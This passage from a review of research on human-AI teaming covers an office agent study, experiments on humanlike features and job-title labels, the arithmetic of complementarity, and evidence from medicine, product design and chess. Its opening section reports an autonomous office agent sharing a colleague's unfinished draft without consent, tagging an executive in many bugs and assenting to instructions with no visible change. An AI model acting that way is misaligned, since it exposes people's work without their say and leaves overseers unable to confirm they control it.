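In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (September 2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had used for real work over five months. The agent had its own account, remembered each team's work, and could read chats, edit documents, file bug reports and schedule meetings without being asked. They interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

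The agent was sometimes very useful. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the team's technical leads then approved the design. It also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

Many of the agent's failures came from a lack of common ground with the team. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, although the team knew that some were old drafts. It once left a series of comments about contradictions between documents, and many developers lost time dealing with them the next morning. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it couldn't tell who normally handled them. When someone asked a colleague how a poster was coming along, the agent shared a link to the unfinished draft. It had permission to open the file, but the poster's creator hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet.

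People also misread the agent's signals. In these teams an emoji under a message often meant that someone had seen it or was dealing with it, the kind of signal that the commander in the army exercise lacked. The agent used emojis too, and one participant said this made the signals harder to interpret. Another described a "bystander effect", in which a request for help went unanswered because colleagues saw the agent's reaction and assumed that someone was handling it.

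Directing the agent was difficult for a different reason. One participant told it to respond less often and it agreed, but the participant could not find out what, if anything, had changed in its memory. People can easily mistake such fluent agreement for control over the agent. Participants also found it hard to predict from the agent's successes how it would do at other things, because it could be excellent at debugging and still get basic social norms wrong, a combination they rarely saw in people.

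Better common ground can conflict with privacy. The developers had stopped the agent from using private conversations when it worked in the group chat. This protected people, but a manager couldn't give the agent background information privately, as they might with a human colleague. Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats the agent couldn't read. The agent then knew less about the team's work, and so did colleagues left out of the new chats.

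Some teams dealt with these problems by treating the agent as a new employee and giving it low-risk tasks first. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing agents to start with little freedom to act unprompted and get more as they prove reliable. This is sensible given the teams' experience, but the study did not compare gradual and immediate freedom. It is also unclear how a good record at debugging should count when a team decides whether to let the agent message a vice-president.

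The study shows that such breakdowns happen in real teams, and the interviews help explain how, but it can't show how common they are. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with different opinions and jobs, eight of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less, and there were no comparison teams without it. The agent's developers were among the paper's authors, although separate researchers at the same company ran the interviews and analysis. The company had also made the agent unusually forward on purpose, to see how people would react.

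Records of the work could fill some of the gaps. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced decisions through the logs of three scientific experiments and found that between 52% and 62% of the human's decisions drew on another team member's idea, finding or correction. A company could use its chat logs to test for the bystander effect by randomly switching the agent's emoji reactions on or off each week and measuring how long requests for help wait for a human reply. If the reactions delay replies, the agent could instead post a message saying that nobody has picked up the request yet.

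## How social a working machine should seem

Designers chose the emoji reactions that confused the office teams, just as they choose a machine's face, voice, name and job title. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, distinguish humanlike features from anthropomorphism, which is how users interpret them. Designers control only the features. People may think a plain barrel is hungry and ignore a carefully drawn avatar. A feature can also change how people feel about a machine without changing how much they rely on it or how well the work gets done. Most experiments measure feelings, some measure reliance, and few measure the quality of the work.

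### Faces, voices and names

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest had the same car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. Everyone then had a practically unavoidable crash caused by another driver. People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, and blamed it less for the crash.

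The experiment introduced the name, gender and voice together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also did not test whether people could tell when Iris was driving badly, so the extra trust may or may not have been deserved.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied such features separately. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated chatbot for investment advice and rate on a seven-point scale how humanlike it seemed.

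| Feature | Humanlike version | Machinelike version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: friendly small talk or distant instructions | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Picture: photo of a person or image of a computer | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name: "David" or a bot code | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

The chatbot's name made no difference, and the effect of its picture was borderline. This suggests that the voice had more effect than the name in the driving simulator, although a name may work differently in a car. None of the chatbot's features, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on trust.

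In a study by Reani and colleagues, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it more. The researchers infer that humanlike features affect trust by changing how humanlike the chatbot seems, and that trust then makes its advice seem less risky. But they could not randomly assign perceptions, and people who liked the advice may have rated the chatbot higher on everything.

The link between perceived humanlikeness and perceived risk also depended on financial knowledge. Among people who knew little about finance, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with a 0.093 drop in perceived risk through trust in the chatbot's competence and a direct rise of 0.042 that was not statistically significant, a net change of about −0.05. Among knowledgeable people, the drop through trust was 0.060 and the direct rise was 0.161, a net change of about +0.10. A humanlike advisor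 may slightly reassure the people least able to check its advice while making others more wary. These effects are small, and nobody in the experiment invested any money.

Humanlike features may matter more once a machine starts making mistakes. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell less, especially when people were more uncertain. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

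De Visser and colleagues call this resistance "trust resilience". It helps when a good machine makes a single unlucky error and its user would otherwise abandon it. But the advice in these experiments was getting worse, so the people who lost trust fastest were adjusting correctly. In the simple equation for how trust follows performance, a humanlike agent seems to increase the time constant *τ*, which delays the user's reaction to a lasting fault.

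### Speaking as "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) reports an online experiment with 2,165 Americans. The experiment varied two cues that don't show whether an answer is correct: whether a simulated language model called itself "I" or "the system", and whether it added speech to its text answers. Adding speech made the system seem more humanlike and its information more accurate. The word "I" also made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested.

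Banning "I" altogether could leave users unsure who did what. If a coding agent writes "I deleted three files", its user knows who did it, while "Three files deleted" could refer to a colleague's work. "I'm confident this is right" is riskier, because the user may credit the agent with a person's ability to judge their own work. Designers could allow the first person for actions that a log can confirm and require evidence for claims about confidence.

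### Warmth and task performance

Machines can seem warm without words. Psychologists have found that people judge each other largely on warmth, which concerns intentions, and competence, which concerns ability. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, applied this finding to simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots. The robots had to find a hidden target area, and the task ended when all ten were inside it. A robot that found the target kept exploring for a set time while broadcasting the location to its neighbours, and then drove there.

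Miyauchi and colleagues varied the broadcasting time, the robots' speed and the distance they kept from each other, which produced 125 teams. Ninety people watched 15 teams each and rated their warmth and competence on seven-point scales. Teams that broadcast for longer seemed warmer, and those that broadcast for 16 seconds scored about 0.7 points higher than those that did not broadcast. Observers described broadcasting as helping the other robots. Teams that spread out more seemed more competent. Speed affected how long the teams took to finish but had no detectable effect on either rating, although observers knew the goal was to finish as quickly as possible.

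Observers also rated how much they would like each team as teammates. The standardised coefficients for predicting this preference were 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for perceived warmth and 0.12 for actual performance. The comparison probably understates the role of performance, because a quick finish may make a team look competent, and the coefficient for perceived competence would then include that effect. Each observer also gave all three ratings in a row, which tends to make the ratings agree. Even so, a company that lets staff choose the robots they like best may not get the fastest ones.

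In a second study, 16 people each steered one robot in the team. Their ratings were lower than the observers' for the teams that observers had rated highest on both qualities, and higher for the teams rated lowest. Miyauchi and colleagues think that joining a team changed how people saw it. Chance could also have produced this pattern, because only about 11 observers had rated each team, and extreme scores from so few people usually move towards the average when measured again.

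Robots in this experiment seemed warm when they shared the location, which helped the other robots find the target. Friendly phrasing can also make a machine seem warm, but it can do so without helping anyone.

### Team-building before the task

Rivers, Lohani and colleagues (2016) tested whether people work differently with a machine after a team-building conversation. Their study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, *The Trust Project*, randomly assigned 66 people to have either a social and emotional conversation with a simulated robot or a purely informational one. Each person then did two tasks with the robot. In one, a variation on Nass and colleagues' desert task, they ranked objects by their value for surviving on the moon. As in the desert experiment, the robot produced its rankings by reordering the person's own. In the other, they searched simulated messages and satellite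 pictures for a suspected bomber.

After the social conversation, people who trusted the robot more moved further towards its rankings (a standardised slope of 0.60). After the informational one, trust had almost no relationship with how far people moved (0.004). The difference between the slopes fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and the analysis included only about 40 people. The social group also felt better able to cope with stress (4.20 compared with 3.76).

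The stronger link between trust and reliance would be a success, as Rivers and colleagues regard it, if people's trust reflected the quality of the advice, but the robot had no expertise. Rivers and colleagues measured how far people moved their answers towards the robot's but did not report whether the final answers improved. The stress result is more promising, because feeling able to cope could matter on a dangerous mission whether the person or the robot has the better ranking.

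A team with an hour to prepare would probably do better to spend it watching the machine fail, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's trainees did.

### Measuring whether people feel part of a team

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires with answers from 1 to 6. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about the partner, such as whether the partner made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items, three each about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

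In one study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on their partner's hints. Each student played with another person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. The partners could communicate only through preset hints. Students found out which partner was human after the games but before rating their partners.

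| Partner | Average cooperativity rating |
|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 |
| Learned program | 2.4 |

The difference between the two programs was about three times as large as the difference between the better one and a person. The items about the team as a whole showed a similar pattern. Perceived teamwork therefore seems to depend more on how a partner plays than on whether it is human. Some of the difference may reflect game results, because programs trained with a single partner tend to play badly with others.

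People answered the cooperativity items consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.90 in every sample. (This statistic approaches 1 when a scale's items measure the same thing.) Answers to the items about the person's own contribution were much less consistent in the card game, with values of 0.37 to 0.50, so designers should draw conclusions cautiously from that part of the scale. Both questionnaires measure perceptions, so a high score does not mean that the team did well.

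### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies now give AI agents job titles and list them on their organization charts. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which labeling the source of work an "AI employee" had no significant effect on managers in general. The label did lead managers to catch fewer errors if their companies already listed AI agents on their charts. Two articles about the experiment give the decline as 18%: O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) and, in Harvard Business Review, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026).

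Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said that their companies did this. About a week later, they gave the managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. They told some managers that the documents had been drafted with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and others that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in every case. The final analysis covered 813 managers.

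The table gives the effect of the "AI employee" description compared with "AI tool".

| Outcome | All managers | No agents on company charts | Agents on company charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at finding errors (0 to 1) | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Asking for a second review that could cost them money | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
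| Share of responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their corrections that were right. In the last column, it fell about 16% from 0.44. The share of errors found fell 19%, from 37% to about 30%, so the 18% reported in the press is about right for this subgroup but wrong for managers in general. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an MIT article by Krass, does report that the overall differences were insignificant.

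If 23% of the final sample had agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, roughly 60 per description. The evidence that the label affected them differently from other managers is strong for second reviews (*p* < 0.01), weaker for accuracy (*p* < 0.05) and weakest for responsibility (*p* < 0.1). Companies chose whether to list agents, and those that did tended to be larger. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but some other difference between the companies might.

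The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the finance version, managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a newer tool more carefully. This difference can't easily explain why only one subgroup reacted, but a cleaner test would give the AI tool and ALEX-3 the same history.

The extra requests for review were probably often the right choice, although Kropp described them to Fortune (2026) as buck-passing. The experiment paid managers who asked for review when they had found less than half of the errors and penalised those who asked when they had found more. Most had probably found less than half. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance more closely. In an office, the extra requests would still take up a second reviewer's time.

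Managers did not become less accurate when they thought a human employee had written the documents, so the subgroup was not simply treating ALEX-3 like a human subordinate. In Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles suggests that someone who calls their spreadsheet Steve may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that colleagues ask why their agent, "Kevin", got something wrong. Wiles recommends that each agent have a specific owner who answers for its errors. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test whether it would make people check more carefully.

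Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises companies to treat agents more like employees, by which he means giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, and keeping people responsible for oversight. Although this sounds like the opposite of the previous recommendation, the two are largely compatible, because a company can do all of this without giving the agent a human name or a box on the staff chart.

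### Teammates or tools

The dispute over job titles is part of a broader one about whether designers should aim for teammates at all. If Lyons and colleagues are right that people draw on their habits of cooperation when they work with an autonomous machine, designers can make the machine easier to work with by having it show its intentions and respond to its partner's needs. This would help most on missions where nobody can plan every step.

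The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the teammate model is a mistake. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), he argues that people are responsible for what computers do. He also argues that designers who stop imagining computers as partners will make better use of computers' strengths, such as running sophisticated algorithms and processing data from advanced sensors. In *Human Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), he dismisses pictures of humans shaking hands with robots as archaic.

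He also rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and treats them as separate dimensions. His example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a safe dose from sensor readings and the patient's condition |
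| **Low human control** | A drip gives a fixed amount | Software chooses the doses from sensor readings, which can't detect how much pain the patient feels |

Shneiderman prefers the top right design, which would also explain its limits to the patient and let hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices. It combines the patient's knowledge of the pain with the software's data on safe doses. However, the trade-off returns when the patient wants more than the software allows, because only one of them can determine the dose. A system can be high on both dimensions by dividing up the decisions, but the designer still has to choose whether the person or the software makes each one. Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers have to act without waiting for a person.

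The evidence partly supports both positions. In favour of Lyons and colleagues, people responded to dependence and to a partner's play as they might with another person, and the software pilot's teams did worse when it did not volunteer information. But social habits may lead people to follow worthless advice, as in the desert experiment. Habits of cooperation evolved among partners who had something to lose, and a machine can give the same signals without risking anything.

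The org-chart experiment supports Shneiderman's concern about responsibility, but only in some companies. Calling a machine a tool also offers little protection. Managers who thought they were reviewing a tool's work found only 41% of the errors, and the Tesla driver in Florida was using a system that the company sold as driver assistance.

The two sides disagree more about words than about design. Johnson and colleagues are among those Shneiderman criticizes for calling computers partners. Yet their hose-carrying robot let its operator preview and change its actions, which is very close to what he asks of a good tool. Designers can use the teammate model's approach to coordination without claiming that the machine is an equal.

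### A rescue robot and a coding agent

Suppose one designer is building a robot that searches collapsed buildings with a crew of two, and another is building an agent that fixes bugs and prepares database changes for a developer to review. The following choices fit the evidence, although nobody has tested either set of choices as a whole.

| Choice | Rescue robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Lights that show where it will move next; no face | Text and a list of changes; no portrait |
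| Voice | Short spoken alerts for the crew | None unless the developer asks for it |
| Name | A short call sign | A product name |
| First person | For actions and current status | For actions that the log confirms |
| Warmth | Calm and reassuring towards survivors, plain towards the crew | Polite, with no praise for the developer or itself |
| Role label | Search robot, with a named operator | Coding tool, with a named owner for each change |
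| Preparation | Joint drills that include failures | Practice reviews with planted errors |

The robot has more social features than the coding agent because its crew has more use for them. Crew members may have their hands full and be unable to look at a screen, so a voice is practical, and a call sign lets them address one robot among several. A developer using the coding agent is already reading the code, and a voice would make the agent's explanation sound more confident without making it easier to check.

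The robot also deals with trapped survivors and the rescue crew, who need different things from it. A survivor can't do much with a probability estimate but may cope better with a calm voice. Often the best voice would be a human rescuer's, relayed through the robot, and the survivor should know whether a person is listening. The crew have to decide where to dig, so a reassuring tone could do harm if it makes an uncertain report sound definite. They need to know which rooms the robot searched, what it could not see and how uncertain its sensor readings were.

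The crew could test the doubtful choices in drills. For example, they could use spoken alerts in half the drills and text in the rest, have the robot wrongly report some rooms as empty, and count how many of those rooms they search again.

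## Whether people and machines together beat either alone

A person and a machine can work together smoothly and still do worse than one of them would have done alone. Many studies compare the pair only with the unaided person. If the pair does better, the machine has helped, but it might have done better still alone. Complementarity is the stricter result, in which the pair outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. Helping the person may be enough where the law or ethics requires a human decision. Otherwise, unless the pair beats both, an organisation interested only in results would do better to use the stronger of the two alone.

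### What the pair has to get right

Suppose a person and a machine both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they would on average get these results:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 18 | 2 |

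They disagree in 26 cases, and one of them must be right each time. The pair's accuracy depends on how the person settles those disagreements:

- **Always following the machine:** 72 + 18 = 90%
- **Choosing at random:** 72 + 13 = 85%
- **Always choosing correctly:** 72 + 26 = 98%

If the person picks the right side in a share *q* of disagreements, the pair's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26*q*. The pair matches the machine's 0.90 when *q* = 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. A person who picks the right side 60% of the time does better than chance, but the pair then scores 87.6%, which is well above the person's 80% but below the machine's 90%. Researchers who did not include a machine-only condition would count this as a success.

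Correlated errors make complementarity harder to achieve. The next table keeps the same two accuracies but changes how often both are wrong at once.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Best possible accuracy | Right choices needed to match the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 98% | 69% |
| 6% | 18% | 94% | 78% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, the machine errs only on cases that the person also gets wrong, so the person cannot correct any of its errors. Such overlap is plausible because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, people and AI may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

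The calculation assumes that the pair chooses between two finished answers. Partners who discuss a problem might also correct an error that both had made, which would raise the best performance the pair could achieve.

### The average result

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

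The result depended on the task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did better than that partner when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

It mattered even more which party was better alone. Pairs showed complementarity when the person was better (0.46) and fell short when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

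| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If errors on the hotel reviews were independent, participants chose correctly in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, but they needed 69% to match its accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which fits these figures. Over 95% of the systems they studied left the final decision to a person, so someone who judged the AI's advice poorly could make the combined result much worse.

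These experiments mostly predate the spread of generative AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues thought might be especially useful for creative tasks. Their newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Again, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the second difference to −0.20, which is still significant.

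Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person contributed anything. Comparing the team with the better of the two solo scores also sets a slightly too strict standard, because the higher score may be partly due to chance. This bias is largest when the two scores are close, so it probably can't explain the large losses that occurred when the AI was clearly better.

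Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Advice and conversation

Teaming can produce gains in some settings even if the average effect is a loss. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by about 16. In both cases the pairs did better than either member alone, even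 though Llama was less accurate than the average person.

People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. People who were better at working out what information the AI had gained more from using it, but they were no better at solving problems alone.

Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI recommendations with explanations and could not reply. On average, the pairs still did better than either the person or the AI alone, but they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The pairs achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better of the two answers. On the logical reasoning task, their advantage over the better member was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for which questions were used.

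Riedl and Weidmann attribute the contrast to conversation. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. A cleaner test would randomly assign people either to receive fixed advice from a model or to converse with it, using the same questions for both groups. Both language models are much weaker than today's, and a stronger model would leave less room for a person to improve on it.

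### New products at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The employees spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real business needs, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Professional work often has no single right answer, so experts who did not know who had used AI rated the quality of the proposals. The employees also reported their emotions before and after the task.

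The table gives differences from people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were similarly balanced. Adding a second person to someone with AI barely changed average quality, though it may have helped produce outstanding work. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% from people alone without AI.

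The positive emotions were enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative ones were anxiety, frustration and distress. The results contradict the idea that working with AI has to be lonely or stressful. But they come from a single day with a fairly new tool, among people who had signed up to learn about it, so they can't show how someone would feel after a year in which AI had replaced their colleague.

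The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it shows that AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than AI alone. Many proposals took more than three-quarters of their sentences almost word for word from the AI, so the AI might have produced proposals of similar quality from the same brief.

Everyone listed five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for those with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's approval may have weakened people's judgement, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not come up with them alone. The AI groups still ended up with better ideas because their lists were better.

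### Doctors who use AI

Medical studies often include the missing comparison. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists three randomised studies that tested doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone. The first three rows below come from that commentary. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth study.

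| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (50 doctors) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about care (92 doctors) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing the right diagnosis among ten, in difficult published cases (20 doctors) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis with a structured procedure (70 doctors) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

AI alone scored highest every time, although its lead over doctors with AI was small in the second and fourth rows. All four studies used written cases in which somebody had already gathered and organised the facts, so a doctor's skill at questioning and examining a patient could contribute little.

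In the last trial, Everett and colleagues tried to fix a problem in the first, where doctors with access to GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. They used the same kind of cases but had the doctor and the AI each assess the patient. The AI then listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues credit the procedure for the improvement over the first trial. That is likely but not certain, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use either the structured procedure or an ordinary chatbot.

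The trial also showed how easily the doctor's and the AI's errors can become correlated. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, the overlap was complete in only 3%. The AI had apparently anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has finished.

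Pooling separate judgements is another way to benefit from the different errors people and machines make. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the two made systematically different mistakes. This is good evidence that doctors and AI models complement each other when their diagnoses are pooled. The benefit may not hold when a doctor reads the AI's answer first, because the doctor may simply adopt its mistakes.

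The wider evidence on doctors using language models is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Across two of them, the average gain on combined scores for diagnosis and care was 4.9 percentage points. But the predicted range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, which is too wide to guide a hospital.

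Breast screening has much stronger evidence from real patients. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to either standard reading by two radiologists or screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The rate of false alarms was the same, and radiologists had less work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

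This trial shows that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it in ordinary practice. It had no AI-only group, so it does not show whether radiologists with AI outperform AI alone.

### AI against doctors

Other medical studies compare AI with doctors who don't use it, which shows which is stronger but not how well the two would work together. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before reaching a diagnosis. A Korean news article, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases, while doctors who could use textbooks and the internet managed 36%. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

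The doctors were generalists, and 박 reports the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The 36% is therefore a low estimate of what a hospital can do. The objection applies less to the emergency cases, which were more typical.

Such large gaps make complementarity harder to achieve, because doctors who are right much less often than a machine have to be very good at spotting its errors. They might still contribute in other ways, such as by noticing that a patient is confused about when the pain began.

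### How the advantage shrank in chess

Chess has the longest history of people and machines competing as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had apparently removed much of his advantage in calculating tactics.

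In 2005, a "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, a specialised machine, also lost to the human-computer teams. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their programs to examine the right positions. Programs of the time calculated very well but often misjudged long-term plans, so their errors differed from people's.

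Later programs made far fewer of those errors. Today's best programs are much stronger than any human player, and overruling one in an ordinary game is usually a mistake. Correspondence chess gives people the best remaining chance to contribute, because players may use programs and have days to think, but most top-level games there now end in draws. Tournament results can't show exactly when human help stopped mattering, or whether a patient expert still adds a little.

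The X-ray example shows why such an advantage shrinks. Suppose the person stays at 80% but the machine improves from 90% to 99%, with independent errors. The person can now add at most 0.8 percentage points, down from 8, and has to pick the right side in 96% of disagreements for the pair to match the machine alone. Intervening also becomes much riskier, since choosing at random when they disagree would lower the pair's accuracy to 89.5%.

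### When a joint advantage could last

In chess, unlike in many jobs, a person has little to contribute that a machine lacks. Both can see the whole board, the rules define winning, and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

A person may have information that the machine can't get. Suppose 5% of cases depend on something only the person knows, and the machine has a 50% chance of guessing each of those correctly. Even if it gets every other case right, it will be right only 97.5% of the time. A person who recognises those cases and decides them correctly raises the pair's accuracy to 100%. However well the machine reasons, the person keeps this advantage until the machine gets the missing information. For example, a developer who knows when the finance team runs its reports is useful to a coding agent until someone connects the agent to the calendar.

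Dividing the work can also help, as long as the person and the machine each do the part they are better at. The person then doesn't have to judge every answer. This advantage lasts only while the person is still better at some part, so the division needs revising as the machine improves.

Easy checking gives a team a less reliable advantage. A person who can quickly test two rival answers can settle disagreements correctly and come close to the best possible accuracy, but a machine can often run the same test. A programmer adds little by running tests that an agent can run, and more by noticing that the tests don't cover what the customer asked for.

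People also decide what counts as a good result. When a patient chooses between a longer life and fewer side effects, the right choice depends on what the patient prefers, however accurate the machine's predictions become. This does not automatically give the patient's doctor an advantage over the machine, since a machine could also ask the patient.

An employer can test whether a particular pair of person and machine is worth using by scoring the person, the machine and the pair on comparable samples of past cases with known outcomes. The test should include the information that people normally gather for themselves, and the employer should repeat it whenever the model changes.

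## What happens when the human is removed

If a machine does better alone than with a person's help, the obvious next step is to take the person out. But a person in an automated system usually does several jobs, and a company that removes one of them often moves another to somebody else. It helps to separate five roles:

- **Operator:** controls the machine from moment to moment.
- **Standby monitor:** watches the machine and takes over if something goes wrong.
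- **Exception handler:** deals with situations the machine can't, usually after it sends a request.
- **Goal setter:** decides what the machine should do and what counts as a good result.
- **Answerable party:** has to explain any harm and put it right.

A person monitoring a machine has to notice problems unprompted, which people do badly when the machine rarely fails. A person who only handles exceptions can do other work until a request arrives, but relies on the machine to detect when it needs help.

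The table shows where these roles typically go in four systems.

| Role | Driverless taxi | Airliner with one of two pilots resting | Ship run from shore | AI agent on a freelance job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Software | Autopilot and one pilot | Software or a person on shore | Software |
| Standby monitor | Nobody | The same pilot | A person on shore | Often nobody |
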